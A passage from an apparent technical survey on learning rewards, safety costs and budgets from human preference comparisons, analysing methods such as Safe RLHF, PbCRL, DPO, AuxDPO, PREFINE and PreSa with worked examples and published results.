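Dai and colleagues tested this by collecting overall preferences on responses from the first round of Safe RLHF, keeping the rest of the annotation process the same. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on which response was better overall. When researchers checked a tenth of the data for quality, they approved at least 90% of the separate helpfulness and safety judgments, but less than 80% of the overall ones. Training on the overall preferences made the model more helpful, but improved its harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did.

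These agreement rates are not high, because two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. Asking about each quality separately reduces disagreement over how to weigh the two, but much of the disagreement remains when people judge only one.

Mixing the questions causes problems even if each answer is about only one quality. Suppose half of the answers at the junction are about reward and half about safety, each pair of turns receives the same number of answers, and nobody records which question a person had in mind. Fast then beats medium in 42.5% of their comparisons and slow in 46.4%, while medium and slow tie. The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these results are −0.20 for fast, 0.05 for medium and 0 for slow.

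These scores equal 0.35 × (r − 0.85c). The rate of 0.85 comes from fitting one logistic curve to a mixture of two, and nobody in the example traded reward against cost at that rate. The factor of 0.35 arises because the model treats disagreement between the two criteria as noise, which shrinks the gaps between scores. A policy trained on these scores barely departs from the reference policy. Its expected cost is 1.22, compared with 1.33 for the reference.

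### One score for a mixed crowd

People who answer the same question can also differ in what they want. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who is answering or which criterion they have in mind. They prove that when there is hidden context, a single Bradley-Terry score fitted to unlimited data ranks items by their Borda count, a score from ranked voting. An item's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another item, averaged over all the items it could be compared with, with ties counting as half.

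Suppose 60% of people prefer fast to medium and medium to slow, while the other 40% prefer medium to slow and slow to fast. Each person answers consistently.

| Manoeuvre | Beats fast | Beats medium | Beats slow | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | tie | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Medium | 40% | tie | 100% | 0.63 |
| Slow | 40% | 0% | tie | 0.30 |

Most people prefer fast, but the fitted score ranks medium above fast because everyone ranks medium above slow. It also ranks fast above slow, and would still do so if the majority cared only about saving a second while the minority feared a serious crash. The Borda count uses each person's ranking but not the strength of their preferences, which is a serious limitation for safety.

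*Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on this work, points out that annotators also have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the example, the majority could claim to prefer slow to medium, which would lower medium's Borda count from 0.63 to 0.43 and make fast rank first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a distribution of scores to each item instead of a single number. A wide distribution can be a sign of hidden context, and the policy can then avoid items that some people may rate very low. They leave open when such a distribution matches the spread of people's scores.

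Aggregation always preserves a unanimous preference, because an item that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda count and therefore the higher fitted score. The fitted score can therefore still reflect a safety standard that everyone shares, even when people disagree about goals.

### Shared standards, different goals

Lin and Brown build on this idea. They write person z's reward as

r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a),

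where r_share is −K for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise. They prove that if K is more than 2L times the largest possible user reward, in absolute value, for trajectories of L steps, then everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. A single reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons from this crowd therefore ranks all the safe trajectories above all the unsafe ones.

Because K must be so large, this theorem applies more to prohibitions than to budgets. For the single turn at the junction, where user rewards go up to 2, K would have to exceed 4. A fast turn there has a cost of only 3 at λ = 1, so someone who valued it at 5 would still choose it.

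Lin and Brown note that the split between the two parts of the reward is also not unique. Adding any function to r_share and subtracting it from everyone's r_user leaves all the answers unchanged. Comparing people separates what they share from what they don't, and they may share more than safety. If everyone in the crowd disliked being late, we could not tell from the data whether that dislike belonged with safety or with their goals.

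A reward model fitted to the whole crowd also retains some of the users' goals. If one group supplies a large enough share of the answers, the fitted model ranks all trajectories exactly as that group does. Lin and Brown give a share that guarantees this,

( |T| − 1 ) / ( N + |T| ),

where |T| is the number of trajectories. To find N, take each pair of trajectories that people disagree about, count how many others the group ranks strictly between them, and use the smallest count. With ten trajectories, the share is 90% if the group ranks some disputed pair next to each other, and falls towards 50% as N grows. When they trained a reward model on data in which one group supplied ten times as many answers as the others, it did score safe trajectories above unsafe ones, but it also gave extra reward to the majority's goal.

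They therefore avoid using this reward directly in new tasks. Their method learns a set of safe behaviours from the crowd and lets a new task choose among them:

1. An encoder network reads a batch of comparisons from one person and summarises that person's goals as a short list of numbers. The method does not need to know the goals, but it does need to know which answers came from the same person. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced this step to serve people whose preferences differ.
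2. A second network learns how to act for each summary. In the version called Safe-VPL, it learns from a fitted reward model. In Safe-CPL, it learns directly from the comparisons with contrastive preference learning, so the reward stays implicit.
3. For a new task, a high-level policy picks a summary at each step, and the network from step 2 chooses the action. Training rewards only success at the new task, with a penalty for picking summaries unlike those in the crowd data.

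This procedure accounts for safety through the set of available behaviours, since each person in the crowd would avoid unsafe actions whatever their goal. It does not produce a cost function or a budget.

Lin and Brown tested the method in six simulated control environments, where agents had different targets or preferred speeds but the same safety limits. The comparisons came from formulas rather than people. Performance below is relative to an "oracle" trained with the true safety signal, and cost is relative to training on the new task's reward alone.

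| Method | Task performance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New task's reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Separate safety comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Crowd reward plus task reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Asking separate questions about safety gave results close to the oracle's, while using a simple reward model with answers that combined task performance and safety lost 18% of task performance. The two new methods recovered more than half of that loss and had slightly lower costs than the simple model, though Safe-VPL's cost was still 0.166 in one navigation task.

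The new methods' main advantage appeared when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. Average performance and cost worsened by less than 0.02 for them and by at least 0.1 for the combined reward. Randomly flipping the answers left task performance almost unchanged but made behaviour less safe. This would be expected if safety depends on agreement, because flipped answers make people who all agree appear to disagree.

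A small test modeled on language model responses used one query with three types of response, each in a safe and a harmful version. Training on the task alone scored 0.95 for reward and 0.24 for harm. The new method eliminated the harmful choices, scoring 0.00 for harm, but its reward was lower, at 0.75.

This approach can use demonstrations instead of comparisons. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a method for learning from experts who have different goals but must all avoid the same forbidden states. The method alternates between grouping demonstrations by likely goal and updating its estimates of the goals and the forbidden states. It chooses the forbidden states from those that no expert visited. Varied goals should help identify them. A single expert may avoid a street only because it leads the wrong way, but experts heading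 in every direction would have less reason to avoid it unless it were forbidden.

Even then, a street that nobody used may have been useless rather than forbidden. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so methods look for the smallest set that makes the demonstrations most likely. Searching every combination is intractable, so methods often add constraints one at a time. Preferring a small set is a further assumption, and it tends to permit whatever the data do not clearly rule out.

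### Conditions for recovering both

The following conditions are together sufficient to recover the reward, the cost and the budget, either for a single decision or for the total reward and cost of complete trajectories. The reward is recovered only up to an unknown constant for each starting state, which does not affect the choice of policy.

1. People answer separate questions about reward and safety, and each answer depends only on the quality in question.
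2. Both sets of answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known noise scale. An implicit method must also know the temperature and reference policy behind each set of log-ratios.
3. The number of answers is unlimited, and in every starting state the comparisons connect all the available actions or trajectories.
4. Safety labels, also with known noise, locate the boundary between safe and unsafe in every starting state. This fixes the zero point of the cost.
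5. Someone states the budget relative to that boundary, or as a margin below the reference policy's expected cost. Failing that, one can observe a policy that is optimal under the budget. At the junction, subtracting its combined score of (−1, 0, 0) from the reward of (2, 1, 0) leaves (3, 1, 0), which is λ times the cost with λ = 1. Since λ is above 0, the policy must be using its whole budget, and its expected cost of 0.888 is the budget. If λ were 0, the budget could be any number at or above the policy's expected cost.

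## When the preference model does not fit

Many of the results so far assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy can represent the scores behind them. If either assumption is wrong, collecting more comparisons may only make a wrong estimate more precise. Costs are especially vulnerable because whether a policy stays within its budget depends on the size of the costs as well as their order.

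### Costs with long tails

Suppose three drives have costs of 10, 15 and 100, and the budget is 20. The average cost is about 42, which is over budget. People always call the lower-cost drive of any two safer, and they label only the third drive unsafe. If 0 is the boundary between safe and unsafe, learned costs of −2, −1 and 16 fit all these answers. They are the true costs minus the budget, divided by 5, and their average of about 4.3 is correctly above 0. But learned costs of −2, −1 and 2 also fit the answers, and their average is about −0.3. Under these costs, a policy that produced the three drives equally often would wrongly appear to be within budget.

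Li and colleagues argue that standard Bradley-Terry fitting tends to underestimate costs. In control tasks, one failure often leads to others, so most trajectories have low costs and a few have very high ones. A robot that has just hit an obstacle, for example, is more likely to be in danger over the next few steps. In 5,000 trajectories from a navigation task, the true costs had a long right tail and an average above the budget, while the fitted costs were roughly symmetric, with an average below it.

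They observed this symmetry but did not prove that the Bradley-Terry model causes it. With Bradley-Terry noise, disagreement could in principle still reveal large cost gaps, but a gap of 16 would produce only one contrary answer in about nine million. In practice, one would have to measure a large gap by adding up smaller gaps between intermediate drives.

The answers in Li and colleagues' control experiments came from the true costs and, in the main results, contained no errors. They therefore show only the order of the trajectories and whether each one is over or under the budget. More of these answers might narrow the range of possible costs, because trajectories share steps, but the sizes of the fitted costs would still depend partly on the network and how long it trains.

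### The dead zone

Li and colleagues' method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), trains an explicit cost model. Its loss has three parts, and the first is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on safety comparisons. The second is the label loss from Safe RLHF, which for an unsafe trajectory τ with learned total cost Ĉ(τ) is

−log σ( Ĉ(τ) ).

PbCRL replaces this with

−log σ( Ĉ(τ) − δ ),  where δ > 0.

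The dead zone is the range from 0 to δ. An unsafe trajectory now needs a learned cost above δ, not just above 0, for its label to have a probability above 0.5. With δ = 1, the upward push on an unsafe trajectory with a learned cost of 0 rises from 0.5 to 0.731.

Li and colleagues compare training with and without the dead zone, starting from the same costs and using the same learning rate. They prove that every unsafe trajectory has a higher learned cost with the dead zone at every later training step, and conclude that the dead zone gives the distribution of learned costs a heavier right tail. The proof assumes that each trajectory has its own adjustable score and that training uses only the label loss, whereas the actual method trains a shared network on all three losses.

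The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because costs can be higher without having a longer tail. In the setting of the proof, the gap between the two versions approaches δ for every unsafe trajectory as training continues. The dead zone therefore ends up raising the costs of all unsafe trajectories by the same amount, without spreading them out.

The dead zone introduces an error when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. At the junction, unlimited labels with logistic noise gave costs of 2.11, 0.11 and −0.89 for fast, medium and slow, measured from the boundary. Fitting the same labels with the dead zone (δ = 1) gives 3.04, 0.65 and −0.64. The policy that exactly uses up the budget then seems to exceed it by 0.47. This makes the car more cautious than it needs to be, and more labels would not correct the error.

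The third part of the loss is a signal-to-noise term,

−ζ Var(Ĉ) / H,

where Var(Ĉ) is the variance of the learned costs in a batch, H is the entropy of the batch's preference labels, and ζ is a small weight. H does not depend on the cost model, so within a batch the term simply rewards costs that are spread out. The reason for including it is that a policy learns little from a cost model that scores all trajectories alike. A larger variance raises the upper limit on the gradient that the policy receives, but it doesn't guarantee a larger or more accurate gradient.

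In the first stage of training, the cost model learns from 18,000 queries about recorded trajectories, with δ fixed. In the second, the policy trains against this model, using a multiplier to enforce the budget, while 2,000 further queries about the policy's own trajectories update the model. The method also adjusts δ during this stage so that the share of trajectories the model classifies as unsafe matches the share labelled unsafe. This checks how many trajectories are unsafe but not how high their costs are, and those costs determine the length of the tail.

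### What the dead zone achieved

Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with built-in costs. They compared it with a standard Bradley-Terry cost model, trained with the same number of queries, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Task | Budget | Cost, standard model | Cost, PbCRL | Return, standard model | Return, PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
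| HalfCheetah | 5 | 5.58 | 4.66 | 2494 | 2367 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.91 | 4.62 | 2807 | 2659 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.89 | 4.85 | 5948 | 5247 |
| Goal | 20 | 26.97 | 18.50 | 24.26 | 23.41 |
| Push | 35 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 4.09 | 3.20 |
| Button | 40 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 9.01 | 8.73 |

The standard model led to policies that were over budget on five of the six tasks. PbCRL stayed within budget on all six but had a lower return on each. On Button, the standard model estimated its policy's cost at −0.51, just within the budget of 0, when the true cost was 10.78 over it. The standard model's accuracy on Button was 82%, compared with 80% for PbCRL, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

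On Goal, raising the size of the dead zone, δ, from 0 to 0.1, 1 and 2 lowered the true cost from 28.1 to 27.5, 18.5 and 16.5. A δ of 1 gave the learned cost distribution closest to the true one, but an engineer without the true costs could not make that comparison. Without the second training stage, PbCRL's cost on Goal was 22.7, which is over budget. The signal-to-noise term mainly sped up training, though giving it too large a weight cut the final return on Goal from 23.4 to 6.5.

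Li and colleagues also report that a stricter budget on Goal lowered the standard model's true cost, but gave a worse balance of return and safety than PbCRL. They add that in real use the true budget may be known only through people's labels, so an engineer would not know how much to tighten it.

Not all the results support the long-tail explanation. In a simulated driving task with a blocked road, PbCRL's learned cost distribution was about as far from the true one as the standard model's (5.9 against 6.0, on a measure of how much one distribution must move to match the other). Yet the paper reports that only PbCRL stayed within budget. The dead zone may therefore help partly by making the policy more cautious in general.

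Errors in the preference labels also reduced the advantage. On Goal with clean labels, the same distance measure was 16.8 for PbCRL and 42.7 for the standard model. When 30% of the labels were noisy, it was 82.8 for PbCRL and 79.6 for the standard model. Costs learned from preferences can also be too high. On Goal, Chirra and colleagues' method learned costs so high that its policy used only 8.2 of the budget of 20 and earned a return of 5.8.

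The paper includes a preliminary test on a language model with one billion parameters, using human comparisons from the Safe RLHF dataset. An AI judge found PbCRL's responses less harmful than a baseline's 82.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF's responses.

### How people compare segments

The Bradley-Terry model does not specify what the hidden score measures. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested whether return or regret fits people's choices better. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars in the game, hitting a sheep lost 50, and ordinary moves usually cost a dollar or two.

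Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Knox and colleagues excluded people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

| Model | Average loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Return-based | 0.62 |
| Regret-based | 0.57 |

Regret fits better, but the difference is modest. A loss of 0.57 means the regret model gave a typical recorded answer a probability of about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the return-based model. These figures somewhat understate how well both models predict clear preferences, because participants could also answer "same", and no model can achieve a loss below 0.69 on those answers. Both models use the logistic function, so the comparison tests whether people judge by regret or return, not whether their errors are logistic.

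More direct evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in return, where people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more. Knox and colleagues illustrate why this could matter for safety with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash when the clip ends. In the second, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The second clip has the higher total cost, though most people would presumably prefer it. A cost model that fits their choices would therefore have to move some of the cost of the crash to the approach.

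The study leaves two questions open for safe reinforcement learning. Participants judged financial success, and they may judge danger differently. Each of the van's moves also had only one possible outcome, so the study cannot show whether people allow for luck, as the regret-based account assumes. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that instructions and interface design can influence which they judge.

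The return-based model's results depended on both the amount and the kind of data. Both models led to near-optimal policies with about 180 answers or more, but the regret-based model did so more often with roughly 20 to 90. The data included a second batch of segment pairs that Knox and colleagues collected to help the return-based model. Without that batch, the return-based model produced policies worse than choosing actions at random.

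### Using an advantage as a reward

If people judge by regret but a method assumes they judge by return, the method learns the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines the consequences for policies without a KL penalty. If the learned advantage is exact, the best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less. The highest possible total from any state is therefore 0, whatever the discount factor, and a policy achieves it by choosing the best action at each step. Further reinforcement learning is unnecessary because the scores already identify the best actions.

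However, a learned advantage has errors, and the best action may not score exactly 0. Suppose the junction is a roundabout, where the best exit has an advantage of 0 and an extra lap has an advantage of −0.2. Adding the same constant to every step's score does not change comparisons between segments of equal length, so the learned scores might be 0.5 and 0.3. A car trained to maximise its total score would then circle forever, because each lap adds 0.3, while a car that always took the highest-scoring action would leave at once.

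The paper finds that this kind of failure depends on the largest total reward a policy can earn by returning to the same state. More comparisons between segments of equal length would not remove the unknown constant. Implicit methods avoid the problem because normalised probabilities fix the level of the log-ratios, and the policy acts on them without further optimisation.

Mistaking an advantage for a reward can even be useful when training language models. Developers often train a chatbot as if each response ended the conversation. This would ignore later turns if people's answers reflected only immediate reward, but answers that reflect an advantage already include the response's effect on those turns.

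For costs, the confusion is harmful even when the estimate is exact. If people judge safety by regret, the learned cost of a drive measures how much more dangerous the driver's choices were than the safest ones available. A drive over an icy mountain pass would score 0 if the driver made every decision as safely as possible. A budget on this score therefore limits avoidable danger but not total danger, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not change that.

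### Rewards the policy cannot express

Even if people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the policy network may be unable to represent the reward behind them. DPO's derivation assumes that a policy can assign any probability to any action in any state. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so it cannot produce every combination of log-ratios.

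Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what DPO does in this case with unlimited data. Among the implicit rewards r that the policy can express, it chooses the one that minimises

Σ n(s, a, a′) · KL( P*(a preferred to a′) ‖ P_r(a preferred to a′) ),

where n is the number of times people compared a with a′ in state s, P* is the true probability of the preference, and P_r is the probability that r predicts. If the policy can express the true reward, the minimum is zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise, DPO fits the most frequently compared pairs best, at the expense of the others.

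Their example has three actions and a policy with a single parameter θ. Applied to the junction, the policy gives fast, medium and slow turns probabilities proportional to e^−θ, e^θ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0. With β = 1, the implicit rewards relative to slow are −θ, θ and 0, so no value of θ can produce the true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The learned value of θ depends on which pairs people compare.

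| Most common comparison | Policy (fast, medium, slow) | Average reward | Regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium with slow | (0.090, 0.665, 0.245) | 0.845 | 0.579 |
| Fast with medium | (0.507, 0.186, 0.307) | 1.199 | 1.121 |
| Fast with slow | (0.867, 0.016, 0.117) | 1.750 | 1.092 |
| All pairs equally | (0.481, 0.205, 0.314) | 1.167 | 1.109 |
| Best policy of this form | (0.664, 0.091, 0.245) | 1.419 | 1.154 |

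In the first three rows, nearly all the comparisons are of the named pair, but people also compare the other pairs. The reference policy's average reward and objective are both 1. When most comparisons are between medium and slow turns, DPO raises the probability of medium turns, which in this policy also lowers the probability of fast turns. Training therefore makes the policy worse than the reference, even though the data are unlimited and cover every pair.

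The same limitation can make safety training dangerous. Suppose people compare the turns for safety, and most comparisons are again between medium and slow. DPO learns that medium turns are more dangerous than slow ones and makes them less likely, but this raises the probability of fast turns to 0.665 and the expected cost from 1.33 to 2.09. In practice, such a mix of comparisons could arise when the recorded behaviour is mostly cautious. A more flexible policy would help, and a different mix of pairs might, but more data with the same mix would not.

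A separate reward model avoids this particular problem if it can represent the true reward. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy that the network can express, which is the last row of the table. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO to get close to this result without a separate reward model. It adds an adjustable offset ξ to the implicit reward of each response in the training data:

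L = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(a⁺|s)/π_ref(a⁺|s) ) − β log( π_θ(a⁻|s)/π_ref(a⁻|s) ) + ξ(s, a⁺) − ξ(s, a⁻) ) ].

Without restrictions, the offsets could explain all the preferences and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore adds a penalty that pushes them towards satisfying

E[ ξ(s, a) ∇ log π_ref(a|s) ] = 0,

where the average is over prompts and the reference policy's responses, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Offsets that satisfy this condition represent the part of the reward that would not affect a small reinforcement learning step away from the reference policy.

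At the junction, the condition requires fast and medium to have the same offset relative to slow. An offset of 1.5 and θ = −0.5 then reproduce all the true reward gaps, regardless of which pairs people compare most. But the best value of θ is about −1.0, so the correction is only partial. Gopalan and colleagues' guarantee applies when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference policy. With β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050, close to the best value of −0.053.

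The AuxDPO experiments used three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks. Some training data came from the benchmarks and some from a separate preference dataset. AuxDPO had higher accuracy than DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data source. After AuxDPO training on the separate dataset, the largest model answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before either type of training.

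Despite these gains in accuracy, the log-ratios still do not equal the rewards. At the junction, AuxDPO's policy gives medium an implicit reward 0.5 lower than slow's, although medium's true reward is 1 higher. The offsets make up the 1.5 difference, but they exist only for responses in the training data. Better training could not correct the order of this policy's log-ratios, because even the best policy in the table gives slow a higher log-ratio than medium.

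## Experiments in simulated control

A policy may behave well even if its log-ratios represent the reward incorrectly, so researchers usually judge implicit methods by the trained policy's behaviour. Two methods from 2026, PREFINE and PreSa, use log-ratios to train policies for simulated robots and cars, with safety as one of the aims. Both learn offline, from recorded behaviour alone, and use recordings from the same benchmark.

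### How DSRL scores a policy

The experiments use the DSRL benchmark, described in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It provides recorded trajectories for 38 tasks, along with the true reward and cost of each step. The trajectories come from many policies trained under different cost limits, so the recorded behavior ranges from cautious to reckless. In some tasks, a robot should run as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit. Other tasks involve reaching goals while avoiding hazards, or driving a car through traffic.

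DSRL rescales both totals so that tasks are easier to compare:

normalised reward = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),  normalised cost = C / b.

Here R and C are the policy's average total reward and cost, R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest total rewards recorded for the task, and b is the budget. A small constant added to C and b keeps the second ratio defined when b is 0. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. Its normalised reward is negative when R is below R_min.

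This criterion can hide violations. Like any budget on average cost, it does not require safety in every state, as *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) notes. Studies of PREFINE and PreSa also average the normalised cost over three budgets. If the budgets are 20, 40 and 80, and a method's policies have an average cost of 30 under each, the normalised costs are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. Their average is 0.875, so the method counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest budget by 50%. PreSa likewise exceeded the strictest budget on the DroneCircle task, where its normalised costs were 1.34, 0.55 and 0.29, but it counted as safe because the reported average was 0.72.

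### PREFINE

Verma and colleagues first train a policy, π_ref, to imitate the high-reward recordings regardless of cost, so it earns a high reward but ignores safety. They then sort the recordings by total cost and pick 100 preferred trajectories, which have high rewards and costs under the threshold, and 20 non-preferred ones, which have costs over it. The algorithm creates the pairs that DPO needs from these 120 safety labels, so nobody compares one trajectory with another.

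For each step of a preferred trajectory, PREFINE samples another action from the current policy in the same state. It treats the recorded action as preferred and the sampled one as dispreferred, and reverses these labels for a non-preferred trajectory. Verma and colleagues considered taking both actions from recordings, but two recordings rarely contain the same state, and an action from a merely similar state can be unrealistic.

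Write Δ for the difference between the two log-ratios:

Δ = log( π_θ(a⁺|s)/π_ref(a⁺|s) ) − log( π_θ(a⁻|s)/π_ref(a⁻|s) ).

The loss is then

L = −E_safe[ log σ(βΔ) + w log π_θ(a⁺|s) ] − E_unsafe[ log σ(βΔ) ],

where E_safe averages over steps of the preferred trajectories and E_unsafe over steps of the non-preferred ones. The terms with Δ are the DPO loss. The remaining term rewards the policy for imitating the preferred recordings, with weight w (which the paper calls λ).

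The resulting log-ratios may not reflect costs. Suppose that three-quarters of the safe recordings at the junction are medium turns and the rest are slow ones, as might happen if someone chose them for their high reward. The unsafe recordings are all fast turns. A fast turn loses every comparison with another manoeuvre, so its probability keeps falling towards 0. Recorded medium turns beat sampled slow ones, and recorded slow turns beat sampled medium ones. With β = 1 and no imitation term, these two effects balance when medium turns are √3 ≈ 1.73 times as likely as slow ones. Imitation alone would make them three times as likely. In both cases medium turns have a higher log-ratio than slow ones, so the implicit cost would rank them as safer, although their true cost is 1 and that of slow turns is 0.

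### How much reward PREFINE keeps

Verma and colleagues tested PREFINE on 12 DSRL tasks and compared it with four other methods. One imitates the preferred trajectories. PPL starts from the same reference policy as PREFINE and trains on preferences without an imitation term. SafeDICE reweights the recorded behaviour to resemble that of a low-cost policy, and CPQ uses a form of Q-learning that penalises unsafe actions. The published results, averaged over the 12 tasks, are as follows.

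| Method | Average normalised reward | Tasks over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.87 | 12 |
| Imitation of preferred trajectories | 0.57 | 6 |
| PPL | 0.44 | 5 |
| SafeDICE | 0.54 | 2 |
| CPQ | 0.15 | 2 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 1 |

PREFINE exceeded the cost budget only on CarCircle, where its normalised cost was 1.23. SafeDICE stayed within budget on that task and earned a higher reward. On nine of the other 11 tasks, PREFINE had the highest reward of any method within budget.

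These are good results, but they do not support the paper's claim that PREFINE maintains the original reward. The normalised reward stayed at 0.93 on AntVelocity, while the cost fell from 8.04 to 0.13. But the reward dropped from 0.93 to 0.66 on HopperVelocity and from 0.95 to 0.41 on BallRun. On average, it fell by about a quarter. Some loss is probably unavoidable, because the reference policy may earn part of its reward by speeding, but the experiments do not show how much.

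The imitation baseline also had surprisingly high normalised costs for a method trained only on safe trajectories, at 4.23 on AntVelocity and 4.10 on HalfCheetahVelocity. When Gong and colleagues trained a similar baseline on all the safe trajectories, its costs were 0.29 and 0.54 on the same tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the budgets and training details differ, but PREFINE's advantage over plain imitation may depend on having only 100 safe trajectories to imitate.

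In an ablation, Verma and colleagues removed the imitation term. This lowered the cost further, but the return collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps. The DPO terms depend only on the difference between two log-ratios, so training can satisfy them while making the recorded safe actions less likely and other actions more likely. The imitation term prevents this. It also means that PREFINE keeps its reward by copying high-reward recordings, without learning a reward from preferences.

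PREFINE took about 1.5 hours on Walker2dVelocity, while SafeDICE and CPQ each took more than ten. It collects no reward comparisons, and no experiment tests whether its log-ratios recover a reward or a cost, so the quality of its implicit scores is unknown. One could test this with DSRL by adding up the log-ratios along unused trajectories and comparing the totals with the true costs. The result might also depend on the network, because the policies are variational autoencoders, which normally give only a lower bound on an action's log-probability.

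### Are the pairs in the right order?

PREFINE assumes that a sampled action is worse than a recorded action from a safe trajectory. This assumption must sometimes be wrong, especially once the policy becomes safer. A safe trajectory can also contain a few unsafe steps, since its label depends on the total cost.

Verma and colleagues measured a "label mismatch" rate over the first 200,000 steps of training. It fell from about 70% to 62% on HalfCheetahVelocity and from about 54% to 38% on Walker2dVelocity. When they took the alternative action from a recording wherever possible, the rates were higher, falling from about 90% to 75% and from about 75% to 60%, respectively. They conclude that sampling from the current policy gives a cleaner training signal.

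The meaning of these figures is unclear. The paper counts a mismatch when the recorded trajectory and the sampled one have different safe-or-unsafe labels. Read literally, this definition makes a mismatch desirable, because a safe recorded action should be paired with an unsafe alternative. A falling rate would then mean that a growing share of pairs contrast two options with the same label.

If a mismatch instead means that the true order contradicts the assigned one, then 62% of the HalfCheetah pairs were still wrong at the end of the measured period. Training on them should have made the policy more dangerous, yet its final normalised cost was 0.15. The imitation term could account for much of the improvement, because it doesn't use the sampled actions. An experiment that varies the share of deliberately misordered pairs would help settle the question.

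### PreSa

PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment), Gong and colleagues' method, learns from reward comparisons as well as safety labels. For each task, they drew 10,000 pairs of segments from DSRL and marked the segment with the higher total reward in each pair as preferred. They labelled a segment safe if its cost was within its share of the budget. For example, with a budget of 20 for a 200-step trajectory, a 50-step segment could have a cost of up to 5.

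Write S(x) for the sum of the log-ratios along segment x. The reward part of the method is contrastive preference learning (CPL), in the version with a reference policy:

L_pref = −E[ log σ( β_r S(x⁺) − β_r S(x⁻) ) ].

The safety part uses the same sum. With y = +1 for a safe label and y = −1 for an unsafe one, it sets the probability of the label to

p(y|x) = σ( y ( β_s S(x) − z ) ),

where z is the average of β_s S(x) over the recorded segments. A safe segment should therefore score above average and an unsafe one below. The idea comes from prospect theory, a theory in behavioural economics in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The temperatures β_r and β_s can differ.

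PreSa then solves

minimise L_pref  subject to  E[ p(y|x) ] ≥ δ.

The threshold δ, which is unrelated to the dead zone in PbCRL, sets how well the policy must classify the labelled segments. As with a budget, a multiplier moves the constraint into the objective:

L_pref + ν( δ − E[ p(y|x) ] ),  with ν ≥ 0.

Training raises ν while the average probability is below δ and lowers it otherwise. The implementation also weights safe and unsafe segments differently, because one kind often outnumbers the other.

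This constraint differs from the one in the original problem. A budget limits the cost of the policy's behavior, while δ concerns how the policy's log-ratios classify segments that other policies produced. The budget affects training only through the labels, and ν is a penalty on misclassification, not on cost. Gong and colleagues prove that the average probability on a large dataset is close to its value on new segments from the same source. This does not establish their inference that a policy that looks safe on the dataset will remain safe when deployed, because a deployed policy produces its own segments, which come from a different source.

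### One log-ratio, two scores

The sum S(x) has to serve as both a reward score and a safety score. Suppose that, at the junction, people's reward comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that they label fast turns unsafe and the other two safe. Fast turns would then need the highest log-ratio to fit the comparisons but the lowest to fit the labels.

PreSa's constrained problem has the following solution when δ = 0.95, both temperatures are 1, and the data contain equal numbers of each turn.

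| Difference between manoeuvres | True reward | True safety (minus the cost) | PreSa's log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast minus medium | 1 | −2 | −7.8 |
| Medium minus slow | 1 | −1 | 0.26 |

The policy almost never turns fast, so it is safe by the standard of the labels. But its log-ratios match neither the reward nor the safety score, and they rank medium and slow in the wrong order for safety. No single λ makes r − λc fit them either, because the gap between medium and slow requires λ = 0.74 and the gap between fast and medium requires λ = 4.4. Under an exact cost budget, the log-ratios would equal r − λc up to a constant, though that would not identify r and c separately.

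The policies in the experiments add a further restriction. For each state, the network outputs a mean action μ(s), and the log-probability of an action a is −‖a − μ(s)‖², as for a Gaussian distribution with a fixed variance. If the reference policy has the same form, the squares of a cancel in the log-ratio:

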